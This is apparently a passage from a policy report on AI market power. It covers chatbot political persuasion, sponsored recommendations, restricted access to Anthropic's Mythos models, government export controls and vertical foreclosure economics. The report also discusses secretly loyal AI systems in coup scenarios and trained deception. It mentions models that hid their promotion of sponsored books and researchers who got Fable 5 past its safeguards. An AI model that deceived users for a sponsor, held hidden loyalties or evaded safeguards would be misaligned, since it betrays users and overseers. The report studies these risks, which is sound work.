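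When the chatbot's intent was hidden, its lead over random choice fell from about 41 percentage points to 21, so a company that wants to stay unnoticed may have to give up half of its influence. Sponsorship labels had no statistically reliable effect on what people chose. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and offered them a dollar instead of their book, most of those who had planned to keep the book still did. The experiment covered a single session and books costing at most ten dollars, so it can't show whether people would become warier with practice or take more care over a bigger decision, such as a mortgage.

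### Agents that choose the shop

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing offers and placing an order. OpenAI already lets people buy from Etsy and Walmart inside ChatGPT, and Google is working with both retailers on purchases through Search and Gemini, according to ICLE. The agent's owner could send orders to whichever shop pays the highest commission. The user would see the product and the price but not the offers the agent skipped. An auditor could check for this by placing the same order from many accounts and comparing the results with prices elsewhere, which is slow but not difficult.

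In a 2026 experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models instructions that hinted at a sponsorship deal, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test and found a simple defence: when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent across ten open-weight models. However, the test involved no human participants, and someone who has handed over the whole purchase won't ask for a table. Maier and colleagues could also still access only two of the 23 models in the original experiment, and auditors have the same difficulty with Grok 3.

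### Personalisation from stored data

Assistants increasingly remember what their users tell them, but there is little evidence so far for the common fear that companies will use this to find each person's weaknesses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) found that giving models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding a view made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Neither result shows what a company could do with years of someone's private conversations.

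Personalisation can also mean telling people what they already want to hear. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested assistants with simulated users who revealed their politics while discussing abortion and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on gun control shifted to match the user's politics.

This is probably the hardest kind of steering to detect, because each user sees only one version and an auditor with a new account sees none of them. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy avoided this problem by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with the assistant's memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges scored the answers for partisan slant. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports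 in its full headline that the answer depends on who is asking.

### How far chatbots change political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest persuasion study in *Science*, testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

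In a related study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in three countries to chatbots that argued for a particular candidate. Brief chats moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even in the run-up to the 2024 American presidential election, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Both teams found that the chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, some of which were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent.

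Later experiments found similar immediate effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On one immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns.

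People will also act on what a chatbot tells them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a chat of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment, and 19.7 points in another. The gains came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

The best evidence on persistence is less alarming. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that chatbots beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. However, these results come from a single conversation, while people may talk to the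 same assistant every day, and it is still unknown whether repetition sustains the effect.

### From paid experiments to ordinary use

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and researchers instructed the chatbots to argue for one side. Ordinary users can close the app or change the subject, but they do ask about politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters using ChatGPT to research their ballots, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. These reports establish that a slanted answer could reach voters, but not that one has changed an election.

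A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that 40 percent of 10 million voters use one company's assistant, a tenth of those users discuss the election with it at length, and the conversation changes the vote of 2 in every 100 of them:

10,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 8,000 votes

If all 8,000 switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 16,000 votes, or 0.16 percent of the total. That would decide only a very close race. The company could reach more people by having the assistant bring up politics unasked, but then more people would notice.

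Its assistant would also have to compete with the news, friends and the campaigns, which are experimenting with AI to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). People can also learn to resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. This short warning cut the change in their views by about 48 percent.

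A warning worked well here but poorly in the bookshop, perhaps because people defend political views they already hold, whereas few have a settled opinion of a book they've never read. Whatever the reason, the company that controls the interface decides whether its users see a warning.

A company caught slanting its assistant would also lose influence over its users. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Users can discount what a slanted assistant tells them or switch to another one, but only if they discover the slant, as they did with Grok in May 2025.

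### What compute adds

Tailored persuasion used to be expensive because someone had to profile each target and write a message to fit. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* suggests that language models may soon remove that limit. In the contest with the debaters, the chatbot typically sent six replies of about 300 words each per conversation. At an assumed price of $20 per million words, generating 1,800 words for each of 100 million people would cost about $3.6 million. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made some models more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidate replies and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Generating 12 candidates for every reply would raise the cost to about $43 million. A large company or a well-funded campaign could afford either amount without owning a data centre.

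Persuading people doesn't require a frontier model, either. The same selection method raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute would add only about 1.6 points. Controlling compute therefore makes an interface owner only slightly more persuasive. The scarce resource is people's attention, which Hackenburg and colleagues identify as a main obstacle to mass persuasion, and the owner of a popular interface already has it.

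Losing an outside supplier that could object to misuse matters only if suppliers would object, and the experiments suggest they might not. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to argue the assigned political position in every conversation. In the bookshop experiment, models from five developers promoted sponsored books and concealed that they were doing so. But a supplier would probably watch a phone maker with hundreds of millions of users more closely than a university experiment.

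Suppliers can also do some steering. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company whose models serve both sides of a political contest could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access.

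## Withholding, withdrawing and reserving access to AI

Developers also control who can use their models. A developer can refuse a customer, cut off one who already depends on the service, or keep its strongest models for itself and a few chosen partners. A customer who is refused loses an opportunity, while a cut-off can also break software and disrupt working habits that the customer has built around the model. Reserving a model doesn't take away anything people already had, but those without it may fall behind those who have it.

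### Refusing a request

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the service passed some requests for help building advanced AI to a less capable model without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). AI researchers found the passage and protested, and Anthropic apologised within days. It promised to show users whenever a request fell back to the older Opus 4.8, and to give businesses using the API a reason.

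Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, and it also didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The new policy gave users notice but no way to appeal a mistaken refusal. They could try another developer's model, but that wouldn't help much if bans on building competitors are standard across the industry, as Anthropic said. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite, that the company with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else should have access.

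### Cutting off customers

Three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Customers got an apology but had no way to appeal, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

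This cut-off was fairly mild because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A bank that had spent two years building its fraud checks around one model would have had a much harder time.

A developer's ability to cut someone off also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can stop a request that reaches its own servers, but the American military used a special version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on military use or directly see what the military did with the model. A large customer can therefore protect itself by negotiating for a copy the developer can't control, and an open-weight model offers similar protection to anyone with the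 chips to run it. Most people and small businesses have no such option for frontier models.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before others developed similar models.

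The eleven named partners were Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also had access. The cloud suppliers were among the first to get Anthropic's best model even though they compete with it, while OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX were not named as partners. Access then changed several times.

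| Date in 2026 | Who had access | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Just over 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic's invitation |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic's selection and security checks |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5); a small group of partners (Mythos 5) | Ordinary sale; Anthropic's selection |
| 12 June | No customers for either new model | Government order |
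| 26 June | Some American organisations (Mythos 5) | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) | End of the export controls |
| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals, in three tiers | Application to Anthropic |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists (Mythos 5.2); the public (Fable 5.2) | Application; ordinary sale |

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Most people therefore waited nine weeks from the announcement for a model of this class, and those who wanted its full hacking abilities waited longer. At first they had no way to ask for them. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, quoted the phrase "no self-serve sign-up" from Anthropic's documentation.

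Anthropic had a sensible criterion for choosing partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among them, according to 9to5Mac (2026). But Anthropic set the criterion, made the estimates and picked the partners, and an organisation it passed over had no independent body to complain to. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run the work in the medium term.

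Outsiders still received some of the benefit. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairs to a browser or operating system make everyone who uses it safer. But those repairs didn't fix flaws in other companies' own software. The October tiers let those companies apply for access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Mythos 5.2 also costs about two-thirds less than partners paid for Mythos Preview after using up their free credits.

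### Could reserved AI help someone seize power?

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did those people's jobs, a leader could do without their cooperation.

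The argument involves three risk factors. A head of state, general or company executive might have an AI workforce that obeys them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might build systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. These factors reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

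Exclusive access depends heavily on compute. Training costs keep most organisations out of frontier AI, and a company's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems are as efficient as the human brain by then.

Senior people can also influence how a company divides its chips. One percent of Google's roughly 5 million H100 equivalents would be 50,000. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if an executive diverted that many to a private project, because Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute Google DeepMind uses has a range 1.5 million H100 equivalents wide.

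Personal loyalty depends mainly on who writes the system's instructions and whether an army or ministry adopts it. A head of state could arrange both without owning any chips. Secret loyalty requires weak auditing and control over training. Interfaces could help spread a secretly loyal system, perhaps through the office software that civil servants use, but a developer could also sell it to the government directly. Popular interfaces would be useful for propaganda, but none of the three factors requires them. Joint control of compute and interfaces therefore adds little to this argument beyond what control of compute and models provides.

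### How far 2026 has borne the argument out

Forethought acknowledges that all three factors require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Part of that gap has since closed. Forethought lists hacking as a dangerous ability, and within a year Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at it. Forethought also predicted that companies would keep such abilities from the public for safety reasons, as Anthropic then did.

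AI still can't replace a whole workforce. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A civil service couldn't run on a system that fails more than half the time. But Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9 percent, so the current failure rate is weak reassurance about the next few years. Soldiers look harder to replace. Anthropic maintained in its negotiations with the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and an army that needs human soldiers still has people who can refuse an illegal order.

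Competition also makes exclusive access harder to keep. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when one project leads alone, though still serious when several are close. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It had also shared Mythos Preview with dozens of organisations rather than reserving it for one executive. A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research, because the leading company could extend its lead before rivals caught up.

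The risk of secret loyalties is the hardest to judge. In 2025, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Detection may improve as fast as concealment, but auditors often have less access to a model's training data than its developer has. Nobody has found a secretly loyal system in use, but this is only modest evidence that none exists.

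### Governments can restrict access too

A government can control access to AI that it doesn't own. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developers and the government choose those partners together. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so an organisation that officials leave off the list can't use the order to challenge their decision.

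Ten days later the Commerce Department applied compulsory export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases.

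Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research. The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), then lifted the controls on 30 June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers because it can block their revenue. Anthropic's promises all concerned security, but a government could use the same leverage to demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

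Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* interprets the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the administration. That may be part of the explanation, but the administration also pressured OpenAI, which initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI complied but objected to the process as a "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

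The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, so developers and their customers can hardly tell whether officials have followed it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

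### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Its contracts for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

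Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. A few days later the department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

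On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. The government had dropped its main security argument, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude, and relied instead on a lack of trust. The court noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after designating it.

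On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they differ on why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation in its headline to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech". If that view prevails, a developer that insists on limits to military use could lose its government business without criticising anyone in public.

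Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic has had some redress in the meantime, but it waited almost six months for the California judgment. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, describing the harm as financial and "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more were at risk.

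### Are a few large companies easier to command?

The answer depends on whether the government needs one company to comply or all of them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns. Suppose there are five suppliers, and each independently has an even chance of refusing a demand. The probability that at least one agrees is

1 − (½)⁵ ≈ 97%

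Suppose five companies supply AI, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to a government's request. A government that wants to buy a model needs only one company to agree, and the chance of that is about 97 percent, compared with 50 percent if there were a single supplier. But a government that wants to keep a kind of model away from the public needs all five to comply, and the chance of that is (½)⁵, or about 3 percent. A fragmented industry is therefore easier for a government to buy from and harder for it to censor.

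Concentrated compute makes censorship easier again. If the five developers rent from the same three cloud companies, the government could censor all five with one order to each cloud company.

Integrated companies have the money to fight a government in court, and banning Google would disrupt a government that relies on its cloud and phones. They also have more to lose, because an administration could threaten their mergers, export licences and public contracts all at once. The events of 2026 don't show which effect is stronger, because they didn't test a company like Google. Anthropic defied the Pentagon without owning a phone system or much hardware, yet it complied with the June order the same day. Its supporters in the Washington case included four technology trade associations and employees of Google and OpenAI who signed in their personal capacities.

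Large companies may also prefer not to resist. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the June executive order could benefit both the White House and the leading developers. The developers would help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, which could protect them from smaller competitors, while the government would gain a say over who gets the best models. The article appeared before the Commerce Department's order, which did not benefit Anthropic, but a company with better relations in Washington might benefit from such an arrangement.

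Joint control would make such a bargain more powerful and easier to hide. A government that wanted to limit who can use a model and change what it tells everyone else would normally need cooperation from a developer, a cloud company and the owner of an interface. Google is all three, so the government would need only one partner. The public learned about the Pentagon's demands largely because Anthropic rejected them and sued, and a company that was happy with the terms would have no reason to do either.

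## The economics of vertical foreclosure

If Google refused to rent chips to Anthropic, or made Claude harder to reach on Android phones, it would hurt a competitor but also lose revenue. Economists call this vertical foreclosure, in which a firm active at two levels of a supply chain uses its position at one to shut out or weaken rivals at the other. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines foreclosure more generally as using power in one market to restrict output in another.

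Refusing the chips would be input foreclosure, because it denies a rival something it needs to make its product. Hiding the app would be customer foreclosure, because it denies the rival a route to users. Either kind of foreclosure can be partial. Before 1984, large American airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and observers believed that smaller airlines paid high prices for access and got poor positions on the agents' screens. According to Rey and Tirole, most agents didn't look far down the screen. The smaller airlines could still sell tickets, but at a serious disadvantage.

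### Only one monopoly profit

American courts once accepted that a monopolist could easily extend its power from one market into another. In the 1970s Robert Bork and Richard Posner, legal scholars of the "Chicago School", argued that a monopolist usually has no reason to try.

To see why, suppose one company owns all the compute that coding assistants can run on, and serving each subscriber costs it $40 a month. The firms that make the assistants have no costs besides compute. At a monthly price of P dollars, (100 − P) thousand people subscribe. The most profitable price is $70, which brings in 30,000 subscribers and a profit of $900,000 a month.

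If many assistant makers compete and sell at cost, the compute owner can collect the whole monopoly profit by charging them $70 per subscriber. Buying one maker and cutting off the others would not change the price or the profit, because there is one final product and therefore one monopoly profit, which the owner already has. If the owner then raised the retail price to $80, its profit would fall to $800,000 because it would have only 20,000 subscribers. Excluding the other makers could also reduce the profit if some of them had lower costs or attracted subscribers whom the owner's own assistant would not.

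Sometimes a merger also lowers prices. Suppose there is only one assistant maker. The compute owner's best price is again $70 per subscriber, but the maker now adds its own markup and charges the public $85. Only 15,000 people subscribe. The owner earns $450,000 and the maker $225,000, or $675,000 together. Each sets its markup without considering the sales the other loses as a result. If they merge, the price falls to $70, the number of subscribers doubles and the joint profit rises to $900,000. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation.

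The benefit is real but doesn't always require a merger. The owner could instead sell compute to the maker at cost and charge a fixed monthly fee, and the maker would then choose the $70 price itself.

### How exclusion can still pay

The Chicago argument assumes that the monopolist can collect the whole profit without excluding anyone. Later economists found several situations in which it can't. They also found that a firm without a monopoly can sometimes gain by making its rivals' inputs more expensive, a strategy that Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed in the 1980s as "raising rivals' costs". The rival stays in business, but it has to charge more or offer less, and it loses some customers.

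*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) presents a full model of how a merger could have this effect. Two suppliers sell the same input to two competing manufacturers. One supplier merges with one manufacturer and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier then faces less competition and can charge the unmerged manufacturer more. The merged firm profits from its rival's higher costs even though it never had a monopoly on the input. Similarly, Google might gain by withdrawing its AI chips from Anthropic if Amazon and Microsoft then charged Anthropic more.

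Critics of this theory point out that the merged firm would be tempted to resume selling the input and undercut the remaining supplier, which would bring the input price down again. The theory therefore holds only if something keeps the merged firm from selling the input. For a cloud company, that could be a lack of spare capacity because it has filled its data centres with its own work.

Rey and Tirole give a different reply, which applies to a true monopolist. If the compute owner in the earlier example now sells to two makers, it can earn the full $900,000 by selling each one enough compute for 15,000 subscribers, at $70 per subscriber. But once one maker has signed, the owner and the second maker can do better by secretly agreeing on enough compute for 22,500 subscribers. Their joint profit rises from $450,000 to about $506,000. The retail price drops to $62.50, so the first maker loses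 money on every subscriber.

Makers expect this and won't pay $70. In equilibrium, each buys compute for 20,000 subscribers, the retail price is $60, and the owner earns $800,000. With five makers, the price would be $50 and the profit $500,000. The owner loses profit because it can't credibly promise to limit its sales. If it merges with one maker and refuses to supply the rest, the price returns to $70. Foreclosure here protects a monopoly profit that competition among the owner's customers would otherwise erode. The result comes from Hart and Tirole (1990), which sets out when foreclosure is a purpose of a merger and when it is only a consequence.

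Whether the owner can get its $900,000 without excluding a maker depends on what each maker believes about the other's contract. It can if contracts are public and nobody can renegotiate them in private. It also can if a maker that receives an unexpected offer assumes that its competitor received the same one. Rey and Tirole think it more plausible that the maker would not change its belief about the competitor's contract.

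In this theory of foreclosure, a monopolist that sells directly to the public can charge the full monopoly price from the start, because it has no competing customers to reassure. Prices are therefore lower when the monopolised layer is further from the public. This implies that a monopoly of interfaces would be worse for consumers than a monopoly of compute, at least until the compute owner acquires an interface and shuts out the others.

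A rule that forces the compute owner to offer every maker the same terms could also backfire. The owner could no longer make the secret second deal, so the makers would trust the owner, and the price would return to $70. Rey and Tirole acknowledge that this analysis leaves out other benefits such rules may have.

No company has a monopoly on AI compute, so a developer that Google turned away could look elsewhere, though the chips might be slower or more expensive. Rey and Tirole find that when customers have an inferior alternative, an integrated firm may want to sell them a limited amount instead of nothing, because it would rather earn their money than lose the sale to a competitor. Google's sales of computing capacity to Anthropic fit this prediction better than they fit a theory of outright refusal.

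An integrated firm can also lose customers who fear that it will exclude them. In 1995 the telephone company AT&T decided to separate from its equipment factories. Regional telephone companies bought much of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T, so they might have turned to other manufacturers if AT&T had kept the factories. A developer that worries about relying on Google's chips could also turn to other suppliers. Riordan (2005), a review of the economic literature, describes the two traditions as pulling policy in opposite directions, with the Chicago critics favouring a permissive approach and later theories of harm featuring in some merger reviews.

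### When cutting off a rival assistant pays

Suppose a company has both data centres and its own assistant, and rents capacity to a rival assistant. It earns a margin of u on each of the rival's users, which it would lose by cutting the rival off. The rival then keeps a share r of its users by changing supplier. Of the users it loses, a share d move to the company's assistant, where each brings in a margin of v. Cutting off the rival pays when

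(1 − r) × d × v > u

Let v be $12 a month and u be $4. The figures are invented.

| The company's position | r | d | Gain per rival user | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute, weak interface | 0 | 0.25 | $3 | $4 | Loses $1 |
| Replaceable compute, strong interface | 0.5 | 0.5 | $3 | $4 | Loses $1 |
| Scarce compute, strong interface | 0 | 0.5 | $6 | $4 | Gains $2 |

A company that cuts off a rival's compute gives up $4 for each of the rival's users and earns $12 on each one it wins over, so it needs to win more than a third of them to come out ahead. If compute is scarce, the rival can't find another supplier and loses all its users, and a company with a strong interface attracts half of them. A company with a weak interface attracts only a quarter. A strong interface also wins only a quarter if the rival can easily replace the compute, because half of the rival's users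 never leave. Exclusion therefore pays only for a company that controls both layers.

The same formula covers customer foreclosure if u is the commission the company earns by carrying the rival's app and r is the share of users who would still reach the rival if the company didn't carry it.

The example makes joint control look decisive partly because u is $4 in every row. In a real shortage, the company could immediately rent the chips to other waiting customers. Its loss might then be close to zero, and even the company with the weak interface would gain by cutting off its rival. The example also assumes that the rival can't retaliate, that other customers don't leave out of fear, and that no court or regulator intervenes.

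In practice, d may be much lower than one half. If users who lose an assistant move to the others in proportion to market share, most will go to the market leader. Barnett puts ChatGPT at about 75 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025 and Gemini at almost 6 percent. On those shares, Google would pick up only about 6 in every 100 of a small rival's users, for a gain of roughly 70 cents against a loss of $4, and OpenAI would get most of the benefit. The figure for Gemini is probably too low, since Google reported 750 million monthly users of the app for the last quarter of 2025. Google could also promote Gemini on Android to people who had just lost Claude. Still, the calculation suggests that a company with a small assistant has little to gain from denying compute to its rivals.

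A harder objection, which is the Chicago argument again, is that the company could charge the rival more instead of excluding it. Suppose the rival earns $5 per user after paying for compute. It would rather give up nearly all of that than shut down, so the company could collect up to $9 per user by raising its price, compared with $6 from exclusion. Exclusion is more profitable than the higher price only if the rival earns less than $2 per user.

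The two sides may fail to agree on a price, though, because neither knows the other's margins or because the rival expects another price increase next year. The company may also want to stop the rival from growing into a bigger threat, or may care about influence over what people read as well as profit. Even if they do agree, the rival has higher costs and less money to improve its product. The public is still better off than if the rival had closed, but the rival is a weaker check on the company.

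### Worse service instead of refusal

Customers easily notice a price increase or a refusal to supply, but slower answers and tighter usage limits are much easier to explain away. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model through an API and also has an app that competes with its customers' apps. In the model, the company can't easily be caught giving those customers worse service, which may include longer delays, less capacity, lower limits on input length, or missing features. An earlier companion paper by Besanson and Celani (2026) argues that foreclosure in AI will often take this form.

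The model's main result is a formula for the gap between the quality of service that the company gives its own app and the quality it gives each rival, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, it is

gap = { α × m × A × [(1 − A) + B] − p × ρ × η ÷ q } ÷ γ

A is the market share of the company's own app, and B is each rival's share. The company earns a margin of m on each sale of its app. α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the underlying AI service rather than its developers' work. Besanson puts α at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

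Multiplying out the first part gives two gains. The first, αmA(1 − A), comes from serving the company's own app better, which attracts users from everybody else. The second, αmAB, comes from serving a rival worse, which sends some of its users to the company.

The second part, pρη ÷ q, is the API revenue at stake. A rival pays p for access and is active with probability ρ. η measures how strongly that probability depends on q, the quality the rival receives. If rivals can leave easily, η is high and bad service costs the company more API revenue. γ measures how steeply the cost of providing quality rises. A company therefore has most reason to discriminate when its own app is very profitable, API access is cheap and rivals cannot easily leave.

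These directions are plausible, and Besanson expects them to hold for other kinds of demand. But the model has a single supplier, whereas real developers can choose among at least three big ones. Besanson notes that software that sends requests to several AI models makes switching easier and weakens the incentive to discriminate. The formula also treats the API price as fixed, although the company in the model sets it. If the company could freely raise the price, it might prefer that to worsening its service, which brings in no money.

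Three extensions describe other ways to disadvantage a rival. In one, "open early, closed late", a company treats outside developers well until they have built their products around its model. It then lowers the quality as far as it can without making it worthwhile for them to leave. If a developer would earn $10 with another supplier but switching costs $3, the company can degrade the service until the developer earns only $7. Developers who foresee this may never build the product.

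Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved its compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the suspicion as a hypothesis to test, because an ordinary capacity shortage or a change in how people used the model would look much the same from outside.

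Routing bias occurs when an assistant choosing which service should carry out a task favours its owner's service. Besanson finds that the bias grows with the owner's margin, with users' inattention, and with the difficulty of checking the choice afterwards. Competition can counteract it. Microsoft could have sent all of Copilot's work to OpenAI's models, but between September 2025 and March 2026 it added Claude to one part of Copilot after another.

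The last extension covers restricted tiers, in which a developer keeps its best model for selected customers. The developer's gain grows with the ability gap between that model and its public one, and with the share of customers it excludes. Besanson applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, estimating an ability gap of 25 to 40 percent in cybersecurity and an excluded share of 95 percent. Counting customers would give a higher share, since Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers and very few of them had access. But some of the chosen partners compete with Anthropic, and withholding a dangerous model can benefit the public even when it benefits the developer. Besanson concludes that in April the programme met the conditions for a legitimate safety restriction.

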